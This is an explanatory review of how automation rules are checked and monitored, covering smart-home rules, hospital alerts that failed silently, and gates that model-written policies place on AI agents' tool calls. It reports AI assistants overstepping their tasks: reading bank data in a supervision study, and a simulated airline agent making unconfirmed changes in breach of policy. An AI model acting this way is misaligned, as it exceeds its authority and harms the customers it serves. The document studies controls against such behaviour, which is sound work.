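*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people protect themselves better by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an imaginary AI assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group reviewed each action. In another, a model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten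 to the participant for review, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
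| Share of the seven excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Share approved when the assistant asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group with standing rules had the weakest protection, mainly because 114 of its 140 rules were "ask" rules. These left the decision for later, and people then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133.

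The 67% may come from more lenient people, because the strictest may have chosen "never" and so received no request. That can't explain the overall result, because the 40% includes everything that "never" blocked. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, and the difference between that group and the group with a reviewing model was not reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment doesn't show why people with standing rules approved more.

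The 16 "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions that they covered. A household that is unsure about unlocking the door automatically might choose a rule that asks first, but it should expect somebody to tap "yes" most of the time, perhaps while distracted on the drive home.

### One misreading in both the rule and the property

Careful reading doesn't catch an omission if the reader has forgotten the same thing. Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner, in *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces*, reviewed eight platforms for nine kinds of mistake. They found that software could detect most kinds from the rules, but not a missing trigger or a missing action, because detecting those requires knowing what the user meant. In one of their examples, a user sets the porch light to turn off at 11 pm, then comes home late to a dark porch. She had wanted the light to turn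 off only if she was already home.

Suppose that she asks a model to "turn off the porch light at 11" and that the model writes both a rule and a property to check it:

- Rule: IF the time is 11 pm THEN turn off the porch light.
- Property: the porch light is always off just after 11 pm.

The rule passes the check, and it would still pass if the model of the house were perfect and included every delay. The property encodes the AI's interpretation of her request, so the check can only confirm that the rule matches that interpretation. *AutoIoT* had a similar weakness, because the same AI model wrote both the rules and their formal description.

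A small calculation shows how much depends on where the property comes from. Suppose a model misreads 10 requests in 100, and each request has only one possible wrong reading. The property could come from a second author who makes mistakes equally often but independently, or from the same reading as the rule:

| Outcome for 100 requests | Independent property | Property from the same reading |
|---|---|---|
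| Rule and property both right, check passes | 81 | 90 |
| Only the rule wrong, check fails | 9 | 0 |
| Only the property wrong, check fails | 9 | 0 |
| Both wrong, check passes | 1 | 10 |

With an independent property, about 1% of the rules that pass are wrong, and the check raises nine false alarms. If the property and the rule share the same reading, every rule passes and 10% are wrong, the same as with no check. The check would still catch slips in writing the rule, such as a wrong device name, and conflicts with older rules. Nobody seems to have measured how often current models make the same misreading in both texts.

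Asking a second model to write the property would probably give a result between the two columns. The second model might catch a careless mistake by the first, but if its only input is "turn off the porch light at 11", it has no more reason than the first to account for a late return. An independent property needs a source with information that the request leaves out.

One such source is a fixed list of properties for every home, such as the entrance being lit when somebody arrives after dark. The list can also cover safety wishes that people don't state, but it will sometimes flag something a particular household wants, as when Soteria flagged the Christmas-tree alarm. Palekar and colleagues suggest another source, a large collection of other people's rules, but did not test the idea. If most people who turn off a porch light at night add "while I am home", the platform can ask whether this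 user forgot it.

### Showing the situation that goes wrong

The resident herself knows the most about her own intentions, and a counterexample gives her something concrete to judge. McCall and colleagues tested how much of it people need to see in order to write a missing rule. Some participants learned only that a rule was missing. Others also saw the state of the home in which it was needed, and a third group saw the full sequence of events that led there. These shares wrote a correct rule:

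| Information given | Temperature task | Window task |
|---|---|---|
| A rule is missing | 62% | 19% |
| The state in which it is needed | 73% | 50% |
| The full sequence of events | 57% | 20% |

The full sequence was about as useful as no explanation, perhaps because people had to find the important moment in it. When one existing rule was at fault, the kind of explanation made no significant difference. A platform should therefore start with the failing situation, "it is raining and the window is open", and offer the history to anyone who wants it. A shorter or better-presented sequence might do better than the ones in this survey.

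But a counterexample appears only when a check fails, so the porch-light rule would never produce one. The platform needs to show examples of behaviour even when a check passes. If the model that misread the request also picks the examples, it may choose evenings when everyone is home by ten. A program can pick them more systematically by comparing the home's behaviour under two sets of rules.

### Comparing two sets of rules

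Zhao, Zhang and colleagues built such a comparison in *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences* (2021). Their program makes a transition system for each set of rules and finds the states the home can reach under both. For every event that can happen in one of these states, it works out what each set would do and lists the cases where the results differ.

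In their example, a woman called Alice wants her front door locked whenever she is asleep and whenever it is night. Both of her candidate sets lock the door when she falls asleep and when night begins. They differ in what happens if somebody unlocks it later:

- Set A: IF the door unlocks WHILE Alice is asleep and it is night THEN lock the door.
- Set B: IF the door unlocks WHILE Alice is asleep THEN lock the door. IF the door unlocks WHILE it is night THEN lock the door.

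A and B differ in two situations. If somebody unlocks the door while Alice naps during the day, or while she is awake at night, it stays unlocked under A and locks under B. Alice can decide which she wants without working out what "and" does in a condition. The program can also show that two sets with different wording behave identically, so she doesn't have to choose between them.

In the study, 107 people each did six tasks using one of five displays. Two displays showed the sets of rules, either separately or side by side with differences in the text highlighted. Two showed situations where the results differed, either as flowcharts or as questions about what should happen. The fifth showed which properties each set guaranteed.

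For short, simple sets of rules, showing people the plain rules worked well. On one task, people who saw them did significantly better than people who saw the property display, which had no differences to show. Some people thought that display was broken, and others wrongly concluded that the two sets were the same. For long sets with overlapping rules, people who saw differences in behaviour or in properties generally did better and took no longer. The flowcharts were less useful when there were 27 sets to compare or many differing situations, and the property display was less useful when there were many sets or many properties. More than half the participants had some technical background, so a typical household might find all the displays harder to use.

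Before approving a new rule, the resident could compare how the home behaves with and without it. For the porch light, the comparison would show that the light now goes off at 11 pm, but not whether anyone is still out. Zhao and colleagues keep the display short by including only facts that the rules use and merging situations that differ only in something that doesn't affect the result. Neither set of rules checks whether anyone is still out, so the display omits it.

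The platform could avoid this problem by including a few facts in its examples, such as who is home, whether anyone is asleep and what the weather is like, even when no rule mentions them. It could then ask, "It is 11 pm and you are still out. Should the porch light be on or off?" If the resident answers before she sees what the rule would do, the model's interpretation can't influence her. Her answer also gives the checker a property that does not come from the model.

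She will not answer many such questions. One of the six tasks in the experiment had only seven on/off variables but produced 19 situations with different results. A platform would have to choose two or three situations to ask her about for each new rule, preferably those where a wrong answer would leave someone locked out, cold or unsafe.

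## Monitoring and rechecking rules after approval

The resident's answers and the checker's result describe the home on the day she approved the rule. Later changes can make either of them out of date, and a platform will notice only some of these changes:

| Change | How it can undo an earlier check | What could prompt a new check |
|---|---|---|
| A new or edited rule | It triggers an old rule or reverses its action | Saving the rule, unless it sits in an app the checker can't access |
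| A new or replaced device | An old rule refers to a missing identifier, or the new device affects a sensor | Adding the device to the platform |
| A software update | A trigger or command works differently | Installing the update |
| A renamed data field | A condition can never be true again | The renaming, if the platform knows which rules use the field |
| A new resident or a guest | The rule does what it always did, but to somebody who doesn't want it | Usually nothing |
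| A new season | Temperatures or habits leave the range that the model assumed | The calendar |

Whether a rule is safe can depend on who is at home, which is easy to overlook. In *Learning Personalized and Context-Aware Violation Detection Rules in Trigger-Action Apps* (2025), Saeidi, Chukkapalli and colleagues took 39 IFTTT rules and varied the time of day, the rooms, and whether the owner or a visitor was at home. In 1,710 of the resulting situations, two of the researchers judged that the rule could give somebody unintended access to a device or an online account. A standard method, which gives each trigger and action a fixed security label, missed 1,212 of these (71%). The situations were invented and the judgments were the researchers' own. The situations also assumed a flat with one resident, so they would all need to be judged again if a partner moved in.

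### Hospital alerts that stopped

The best-documented silent failures come from hospitals, which use standing rules to remind doctors about tests and drugs. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigates four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

Amiodarone, a heart drug, can damage the thyroid. One rule suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. In November 2009, the hospital's record system changed its internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the code in the rule.

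At first nothing seemed wrong. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients got the new code, but they weren't due for an alert until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear for several test patients while he was demonstrating the system. The hospital fixed it the next day.

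To estimate how many alerts were lost, Wright and colleagues fitted a straight-line trend to the daily counts from before and after the fault, adjusting for weekends. The trend predicted 33,293 alerts during the faulty period, but the system produced 23,519, so about 9,774 (29%) were missing. The number of patients affected was smaller, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient.

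The four cases differ sharply in how people found them:

| Alert | Cause of the failure | Estimated error | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | A new internal code for the drug | 9,774 too few in just over three years | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Two extra conditions, apparently added by accident | 176,708 too few in 850 days | The researchers graphed the counts for all 201 active alerts |
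| Reminders throughout the system | A software upgrade | 859,182 too many in a few days | Users complained immediately |
| Drugs to prevent clots in heart patients | An outside drug-classification service failed after a restart | 69,592 too many in 19 days | Users complained almost immediately |

After the upgrade, the system suggested a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy, an error no doctor could overlook. The missing lead tests were much harder to notice. Somebody had added conditions to the lead-test rule about the child's sex and smoking status without specifying which values should match, so the conditions were always false and the rule could not fire. Similar rules for children aged one, three and four kept working, which probably made the gap less obvious.

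Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 hospital informatics chiefs, and 27 said their organisation had experienced at least one such malfunction. Eighteen had seen one after an upgrade of the record system, and 18 after a change in codes or data fields. The respondents came from a professional mailing list and may not be typical. The survey probably undercounts silent failures, because 24 respondents had learned of malfunctions from users, who rarely report an alert that doesn't appear.

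Later work suggests that the Boston hospital was not unusual. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including trouble with updated codes, upgrades and moving rules between computer systems. An alert can also fail to appear from the start. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes a warning about patients who receive two blood thinners. The organisation had set its duplicate-drug warnings to ignore drugs given by different routes. This is sensible for an antifungal shampoo and a tablet, but it meant that nobody was warned when a patient on a blood-thinning pill was prescribed an injection of another.

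A rule can start to misfire without any change to the software. In April 2023, a Mayo Clinic alert that warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the infection began interrupting nurses far more often. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, found no error in the alert's logic and no recent edits to it, but the clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. The new mask policy was probably not the only cause, since the researchers also blame high staff turnover and the decision to show nurses an alert originally meant for infection-control staff.

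### Noticing that a rule has gone quiet

A rule that never fires leaves no log entry, so monitoring it requires knowing how often it should fire. A silence becomes suspicious after about three times the usual gap between firings, by the same arithmetic as for a trial period. That means about three days for a rule that usually fires daily, but three years for one that fires yearly.

Counting alerts would have exposed the lead fault quickly, because the hospital should have had about 208 lead alerts a day. Counting works less well for a gradual decline like the one in thyroid alerts, since each week looks much like the week before. Comparing the thyroid alerts with the number of patients taking amiodarone would have revealed more. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites a comparison in which six statistical methods for spotting unusual alert counts all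 identified known malfunctions. The methods still need to be tested on faults that nobody has found yet, and for how many false alarms they raise.

Counting is least useful for a home's most important rules, such as closing the water valve when a pipe bursts. The household can test these rules by triggering them on purpose, for instance by wetting the leak sensor and checking that the valve closes. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* examines whether hospitals can use open-source software to automate tests of their alerts.

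The test case has to be up to date too. The amiodarone alert would have passed a test on a patient record from before November 2009, which would have kept code 40, but failed on a new record with the start of treatment set a year back. A yearly test with such a new record would have found the fault before any real patient missed a reminder, because the first new patients were not due for an alert until November 2010.

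### Blocking an action as it happens

Runtime monitoring can also stop a rule from doing harm. Celik, Tan and McDaniel, in *IOTGUARD* (2019), describe a program that sits between the apps and the devices. One of their tests uses a chain like the one Soteria found, in which smoke ends with a locked door. IoTGuard handles it as follows:

1. Before the apps run, IoTGuard adds code in front of every command that they can send to a device.
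2. A sensor detects smoke. The first app tells IoTGuard that it wants to turn on the lights, and waits for an answer. This breaks no property, so IoTGuard allows it.
3. The lights start a second app, which asks to set the house to "home". IoTGuard allows this and records that the second app's action followed from the first's.
4. The "home" setting starts a third app, which asks to lock the front door. IoTGuard's record now contains a path from smoke to a locked door, which breaks a property.
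5. IoTGuard refuses, and the app skips the command. If the household prefers, IoTGuard can ask a person instead.

*VetIoT* (2023) describes an independent reconstruction of the program. The reconstruction also deletes a refused action from the record, so later checks do not treat the door as locked.

IoTGuard checks only the sequence of events that is occurring, so it avoids much of the state explosion that limits model checking. It also uses the settings people chose. For example, one official app turned on a heater at a chosen temperature, and another did the same with the air conditioner. Either app is fine alone, but the same setting in both would run the heater and air conditioner together, so IoTGuard blocked the second command. A check of the apps' code before installation could only warn that some settings might cause this.

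Monitoring can also cover rules that run on outside services. IoTGuard blocked an IFTTT rule that turned on a light in the house whenever anyone on Twitter used the hashtag #ChristmasSpirit. It also applies the same checks to a new rule the first time the rule runs, provided IoTGuard has added its code to that rule.

In the first test, IoTGuard caught all 12 violations in 20 faulty apps and rules that the researchers had written. They then ran 35 official SmartThings apps and 30 IFTTT rules in a simulated home with 29 devices, where IoTGuard enforced 11 properties. Some of the blocked commands only repeated an earlier one, such as switching on a light that was already on. Celik and colleagues did not test IoTGuard with real households, so these results do not show how often it would block something a family wanted.

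### The costs of intervening

IoTGuard adds little delay. Without it, an app took an average of 0.52 seconds to respond to an event. The check added about 90 milliseconds, or 122 milliseconds when ten apps interacted. Real devices often take more than a second to carry out a command, so few people would notice the added delay.

Wrongly blocked actions are a bigger problem. In one of Celik and colleagues' examples, a woman on holiday wants the door to unlock for a security company at a set time. A property that keeps the door locked while she is away would shut the company out. IoTGuard could ask her, but she might be asleep or on a plane. Prompts also share the weakness of "ask" rules, which is that people tend to approve requests as they come in.

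Sometimes blocking either of two conflicting commands could be dangerous, as when water from the sprinklers sets off the app that closes their valve. A home has no default for such conflicts that is as harmless as ending a telephone call. IoTGuard relies on the household to decide beforehand which command to block. If the household hasn't decided, the program either asks or enforces whichever property matched first. Enforcing the first match would keep the water on in a real fire, because the smoke came before the leak. But it would flood the house if burnt toast set off the smoke alarm just before a pipe burst.

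IoTGuard also cannot prevent a violation that no app causes. It can block an app's command to open a window during rain. But if a person opens the window by hand, or rain starts while the window is open, there is no command to block, and preventing damage requires a new action, such as closing the window.

*EnvGuard* (2023) monitors the home's environment for broken properties and then restores them with an action chosen to fit the user's intentions. That action could close the window, but it can also trigger other rules, so it needs checking too.

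IoTGuard also has to modify each app's code, which is impossible if the manufacturer keeps the code on its own servers. *MAVERICK* (2023) instead uses a program that works independently of the apps and the platform. The program keeps a copy of every device's state and updates it from the devices' messages. If a lock reports that it is closed and then loses its connection, the copy could still show the lock as closed after somebody opens it.

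### Rechecking only what a change affects

Rechecking the rules when the household changes something can catch a bad combination earlier than monitoring, which catches it at the last moment. Some of the searches described above took hours, so repeating every search after every edit would be impractical. An incremental checker keeps its earlier results and repeats only the checks that an edit could affect.

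Suppose a home has forty rules. Four of them affect the window, five affect the front door, and neither group can influence the other. The resident adds a rule: IF the front door unlocks THEN turn on the hall heater. An incremental checker would work through these steps:

1. It finds what could trigger the new rule. The five door rules can, because they lock or unlock the door.
2. It finds what the new rule could affect. The heater warms the house, and a warm house triggers the cooling rule that opens the window.
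3. It rechecks the properties that involve the door, the heater or the window, using the ten connected rules.
4. It keeps the earlier results for the other 31 rules.

Because of state explosion, checking ten rules instead of 41 can take far less work. The difference is much smaller in a home where most rules share a setting such as "away", because a change to that setting affects nearly every rule.

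The new rule in this example joined two groups that had been separate. Checking only the door's old group would miss the effect on the window, so the checker has to redraw the connections before it decides what to skip. It must do the same when somebody deletes a rule. Deleting the rule that closes the window when rain begins causes no conflict among the remaining rules, but it breaks the rain property.

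Several members of McCall's survey team had built an incremental analyser called SafeTAP in 2021, two years before the survey. The user fills in property templates, some of which the survey later tested, and SafeTAP reports which rules are involved in a violation. Incremental analysis suits a home where people add rules one at a time, because the report can appear while the resident still remembers what she was trying to do.

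An incremental check is as reliable as a full one if both use the same model and the checker finds every connection. If the model omits the heater's effect on temperature, both checks will miss the open window. Saving a rule or installing an update can start an incremental check automatically, but some changes don't appear in the platform's records, such as a grandmother moving in or new curtains that keep a room warmer. Somebody has to enter such changes in the platform or review the rules from time to time.

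The amiodarone fault shows why renamed data needs the same treatment. The people who changed the code and the people responsible for the alert worked on different parts of the record system. Wright and colleagues recommend tools that show which rules depend on a term before anyone changes it. They also recommend testing all existing rules after an upgrade or an edit to any rule, preferably with a different person from the one who made the change. Testing every rule might have caught the lead fault on the day it began. The person who edited that rule had probably meant to edit another one and would have tested only the intended rule. These recommendations are sensible lessons from the four cases, but the study did not test them.

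### Expiry dates and renewed approval

A platform could give each rule an expiry date so that a forgotten rule doesn't run forever. This works well for a rule that grants access, such as one that unlocks the door for a cleaner on Tuesdays. If the rule lapses by mistake, the cleaner rings the bell and somebody renews it.

Letting a protective rule expire would cause the same failure that went unnoticed in Boston. A rule that closes the water valve after a leak would lapse without warning, and the household would find out when a pipe burst. Rules like this should stay active past their review date, with reminders that continue until somebody responds.

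Renewing rules also takes people's attention. A home with forty rules would produce a renewal request about every nine days if each rule were reviewed yearly, and more than one a day if each were reviewed monthly. At the monthly rate, people would probably start approving requests without reading them. A better request would show how often the rule ran, what has changed in the home since the last approval, and one situation in which the rule would now behave differently. Expiry dates and renewal requests of this kind seem to be untested in homes.

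Hospitals offer some evidence on regular review. The Mayo Clinic required a follow-up report within three months of introducing an alert, but that report could not show the effect of a later change in mask policy. The clinic's panel of more than thirty experts was unfamiliar with the misfiring alert when Al Wahsh and colleagues showed it to them. The researchers conclude that every alert needs a continuing owner after launch. In a home, that could mean recording which adult is responsible for a rule and choosing someone else when that person moves out.

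Their own review covered about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff, and 11 of them produced nearly half of all dismissals. Ranking alerts this way is a quick way to find the noisy ones. But the researchers counted only alerts that appeared between January and June 2023, so the list would have missed any that stopped appearing before January. They leave the long-term effect on staff and patients to further research.

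### Logs and undo

When something goes wrong, a log should let the household trace an action back to the rule behind it. IoTGuard records the app, the event, the conditions, the time and whether it allowed the action, which takes about 80 kilobytes for 500 events. The log can show that the heater came on because a light changed the house's mode, but it doesn't record who approved the rule or what that person asked for. A platform whose model writes the rules could save the approver's name and request with each version of the rule, along with the result of the last check.

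Hospital staff were supposed to enter every rule change by hand in a separate database, but it listed no change to the lead rule since 2006. The researchers then found a little-known automatic log, but a software fault had made it impossible to reconstruct the order or dates of the edits. They had to restore backup tapes from a month before and a month after the failure to see what had changed. A platform should therefore log each change automatically when somebody saves a rule, and periodically test that the log can reproduce an old version.

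Keeping old versions also lets people undo a change. Someone at the hospital eventually removed the two mistaken conditions, again without recording it, and the lead alerts resumed. With a version history, an engineer could have restored the working rule as soon as anyone noticed the problem, but this would not have recovered the reminders that doctors had already missed. Undo is therefore most useful for faults that people notice quickly and whose effects they can reverse, such as a wrong thermostat setting.

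Restoring an old rule can also introduce a new fault. If the resident replaced a lamp in June and later restores the March version of the rule, it will refer to the lamp she threw away. The platform should recheck a restored rule as if it were new.

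## Checking the policies that models write for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, which are functions such as "look up a booking" or "send an email". Many companies give an agent a written policy and rely on the model to follow it. A stricter arrangement puts a gate between the agent and its tools, much as IoTGuard sits between apps and devices. The gate allows or refuses each tool call the agent proposes, under fixed rules. Language models can now draft those rules from the written policy. A person approves them once, and they apply to every conversation the agent has after that.

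Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, show why a company might want a gate. They tested an agent in simulated airline customer-service conversations. Without a gate, 66% of the changes the agent tried to make broke the written policy, most often because the customer had not confirmed them. The agent used Gemma 4 26B, a small model from Google, and a stronger model would probably break fewer rules.

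### From a written clause to a rule

NOMOS, the program they built, turns a policy into a gate in four steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model drafts rules for each clause, and repeats the exercise five times.
3. Ordinary code checks every draft, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps the rules that a majority of the five attempts produced.
4. The program writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

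The model can only write a rule by choosing a condition from a list that a person prepared, such as "the ticket is basic economy", and naming the tools that the rule covers. For each condition, the person also records which tools can change it and which parts of a tool call it reads. The model turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the flight-changing tool when the ticket is basic economy.

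A rule can forbid a call while a condition holds, or block it until a condition holds. If the gate has no record of the ticket type, the basic-economy rule lets the change through, but a rule that blocks changes until the customer confirms keeps blocking them when the confirmation is missing. NOMOS therefore generally uses the "until" form for confirmations and permissions. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so the agent can't get past a rule by claiming that the customer agreed.

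### The rule that blocked its own requirement

A shop's policy told the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation, by finding the customer's account from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. A conversation under that rule would go like this:

1. A customer wants to return a parcel and gives her email address.
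2. The agent calls the tool that finds an account by email.
3. The gate refuses, because the customer is not yet authenticated.
4. The agent tries the tool that uses her name and postcode, and the gate refuses again.
5. No other tool can authenticate her, so the agent can do nothing for the rest of the conversation.

The rule "no action before authentication" creates a deadlock because it also blocks the tools that do the authenticating. The clause behind it is sensible, and the rule follows its wording closely. Someone who read the rule in a list would probably approve it, because they would notice the fault only if they asked which tools do the authenticating. The same pattern appeared in 4 of the 53 rules that the model drafted for the shop.

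NOMOS finds the fault by comparing the tools that a rule blocks with the tools that can satisfy its condition. If a tool is on both lists, the rule blocks a way to satisfy its own condition, so NOMOS removes that tool from the blocked list. The repaired rule still covered ten tools but no longer blocked the two lookups.

A related fault arises when *E* is empty. The airline's agent had no authentication tool, but a much larger model wrote a rule requiring authentication before any of the agent's 14 tools could run, which would have refused every call. NOMOS dropped the rule when the gate loaded the file. The check was therefore still necessary when a stronger model drafted the rules.

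However, NOMOS checks for deadlocks one rule at a time. Suppose one rule blocks order lookups until the customer is authenticated, and another blocks authentication until the agent has looked up an order. Neither rule blocks the action that would lift it, so both pass, but together they prevent the agent from ever doing either. Yu and colleagues confirmed that a pair of rules with this structure loads without a warning. A program could catch it by drawing an arrow from each tool to the tools that must run before it and looking for loops, as iRuler does with home automation rules.

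### What the other checks caught

The checks need only the draft rule, the list of tools and the prepared tables. They found these faults:

| Fault in the draft | Airline, 79 drafts | Shop, 53 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads information that the tool call does not contain | 8 | 1 |
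| No available tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool when it should name particular ones | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

After NOMOS merged duplicates and dropped drafts without a majority, ten airline rules and five shop rules remained. To see what the checks contributed, the researchers drew a new set of drafts with all the checks switched off. Eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five shop rules from that set could not work.

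A rule that cannot work may also block too little. In another test, the model wrote a rule against contacting unknown recipients and applied it to an email tool. The condition read a field called "recipient", but the tool's field was called "recipients", so the rule never fired. A smart-home rule that points to a lamp's old identifier fails in the same way. NOMOS repaired such rules by substituting a broader condition, which allowed the agent to write only to people, channels and addresses that the user had named. In a simulated Slack workspace, where many ordinary tasks involve replying to someone the agent has just read about, the agent completed 57% of harmless tasks before the repair and 14% after it.

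### Replaying old conversations

A rule can pass all of these checks and still mean the opposite of its clause. For example, a telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model wrote a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send them.

NOMOS caught this by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without a gate and counting how many calls each rule would have blocked in conversations that ended successfully. It flags a rule for a given tool when the rule would have blocked at least 90% of these calls. The payment rule would have blocked 47 of 49. The same condition also guarded the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have blocked none of 44 calls, so only the payment rule had to be removed.

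This threshold catches a rule that is almost always wrong, but it would miss one that is wrong occasionally, such as the basic-economy rule. The airline let basic-economy passengers upgrade their cabin as long as they kept their flights, but the same tool handles cabin and flight changes, and the rule blocked both. Yu and colleagues found four upgrades that it had wrongly refused. They had also written airline rules by hand to measure the gate's accuracy, but their basic-economy rule contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. Checking a rule against a property has the same limitation when both rest on the same misreading.

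Replay can also miss rare situations, as a month's trial can. The airline test had 250 recorded conversations, and a situation that arises once in a thousand conversations has only a 22% chance of appearing among them.

### How well the gate worked

The researchers then ran the agent with and without the gate. They counted violations of the hand-written rules, because scoring the gate by its own rules would have guaranteed a good score.

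| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke the policy | 234 of 353 (66%) | 3 of 116 (3%) | 188 of 611 (31%) | 40 of 582 (7%) |
| Conversations that achieved the task | 39% | 48% | 52% | 50% |
| Conversations that achieved it without a violation | 32% | 48% | 41% | 48% |

The gate clearly reduced violations. For the airline, this was partly because it refused 226 attempted changes, after which the agent often found a permitted way to finish. The differences in task success in the middle row could be due to chance, but the airline's gain in violation-free success is statistically significant.

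The shop's gain depends on whether the policy lets one "yes" cover two changes that a customer agrees to at once. The hand-written rules required a separate confirmation for each change. If one "yes" is enough, the shop's agent already completed 47% of tasks without a violation before it had a gate, and the gain almost disappears. Under that reading, violations still fall from 37% to 3% for the airline and from 14% to 5% for the shop.

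The researchers first measured the shop's violation rate at 3.3%. They then asked another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge a sample of calls and compared its verdicts with the records. The model made many mistakes of its own, but the comparison exposed two clauses that the hand-written rules did not fully cover, including one about which card may receive a refund. When the researchers added both clauses to the measurement, the violation rate rose to 7%, although the gate and the conversations had not changed.

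### Searching for a permitted action that should be forbidden

While NOMOS checks whether a rule can function, *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a whole set of rules meets fixed requirements. A language model drafts the rules from descriptions of the tools, examples of ordinary tasks and records of earlier failures. A solver then looks for an action that the rules permit but a requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules and the solver searches again. An administrator reviews the final rules before they go into use.

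To make the search possible, ActGov describes every proposed action by a fixed list of facts, each with a limited number of values. Let *r* be one combination of these facts and *v* the decision to allow or deny. The solver looks for values that satisfy

*D*(*r*) ∧ *P*(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬*A*(*r*, *v*)

Here *D* means that the combination is possible, *P* means that the rules give this decision, and *A* means that the decision meets the requirement. An SMT solver also answers this kind of question for two rules in a home.

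Take a simplified case. A user asks an agent to rename some files, and the tool that renames files can also delete them. The requirement is that the agent may delete something only if the task calls for it. Let *t* mean that the task needs this tool, *d* that the action deletes something, and *i* that the task calls for deletion. The model's draft permits an action whenever *t* is true. The solver looks for a permitted action that breaks the requirement:

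*t* ∧ *d* ∧ ¬*i*

It finds one straight away, a deletion during a renaming task. The model adds a rule that denies deletion unless the task calls for it. Actions are now permitted only when *t* ∧ ¬(*d* ∧ ¬*i*), and the search becomes

*t* ∧ ¬(*d* ∧ ¬*i*) ∧ *d* ∧ ¬*i*

This contradicts itself, so the solver reports that no such action exists. ActGov activates a set of rules only when the solver gives this answer for every requirement.

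As with a model checker's pass, this proves only that the rules meet the listed requirements. If nobody wrote that the agent must not pay the same bill twice, the solver has no formula for a double payment. It will approve rules that allow one, and its report will still be correct. More rounds of drafting or a faster solver would not help, because somebody has to think of the missing requirement. The shop's refund clause was in the written policy, but both the model and the people who wrote rules by hand left it out.

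If the requirements only limit what the agent may do, a policy that denies everything would also pass. In one set of tests without any attacks, model-written rules reduced the share of tasks an agent completed. It completed 77% with no policy and 60% with rules that GPT-5.5 had drafted and people had reviewed. It completed between 28% and 53% with rules that three other models had drafted from less material, in fewer rounds and without human review. With rules drafted for a different collection of tasks, it completed 10%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules become very restrictive on unfamiliar work.

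### Comparing two policies in Cedar

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets a program determine exactly what a change to a policy will do. A Cedar rule permits or forbids a request, which consists of who is asking, what action they want to take, what they want to act on, and circumstances such as the time. A request succeeds only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it, regardless of the order of the rules.

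*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy language that leaves out general loops and side effects so that a program can translate every valid policy into logic a solver can handle. To compare two policies, the solver searches for a request that one allows and the other denies. It will find such a request if one exists, so if it finds none, the policies are equivalent, however differently they are written. In the paper's tests, each query took an average of 75 milliseconds to translate and solve.

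AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* has an example that many reviewers would get wrong. A shop's agent may give a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. Someone edits the exception so that it applies only if the order includes limited-edition products and has more than 200 items. The new text has an extra condition, so it looks stricter. Let *n* be the number of items and *L* mean that the order includes limited-edition products:

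- Old policy: *n* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬*L*
- New policy: *n* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(*L* ∧ *n* > 200)

A request that only the new policy allows, such as an order for 73 limited-edition items, must satisfy *L* ∧ 50 ≤ *n* ≤ 200. The new policy still allows every request the old one did, so the edit only loosens the rules. The tool reports the discount rule as "more permissive" and the shop's refund rule as unchanged.

The same analysis also finds faults within a single version of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, the author wrote "and" instead of "or", so the policy permits refunds for customers whose tier is both gold and platinum, and no customer qualifies. Another permits a discount if the order has at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order. A third policy permits gold customers' refunds below $100, but a separate rule forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. The prohibition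 overrides the permission, so the permission never has any effect.

### Turning ordinary language into Cedar

Several tools now write Cedar policies from plain English. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) reports that AWS released its own tool for general use in March 2026. An administrator describes which tools an agent may use and when, and a language model drafts the policy. A program then checks that the tools and fields exist, looks for conditions that are impossible or always true, and sends any faults back to the model. AWS's technical documentation, *StartPolicyGeneration*, recommends testing the policy in a mode that only logs decisions before using it. Unused drafts are deleted after seven days, but a policy created from a draft does not expire.

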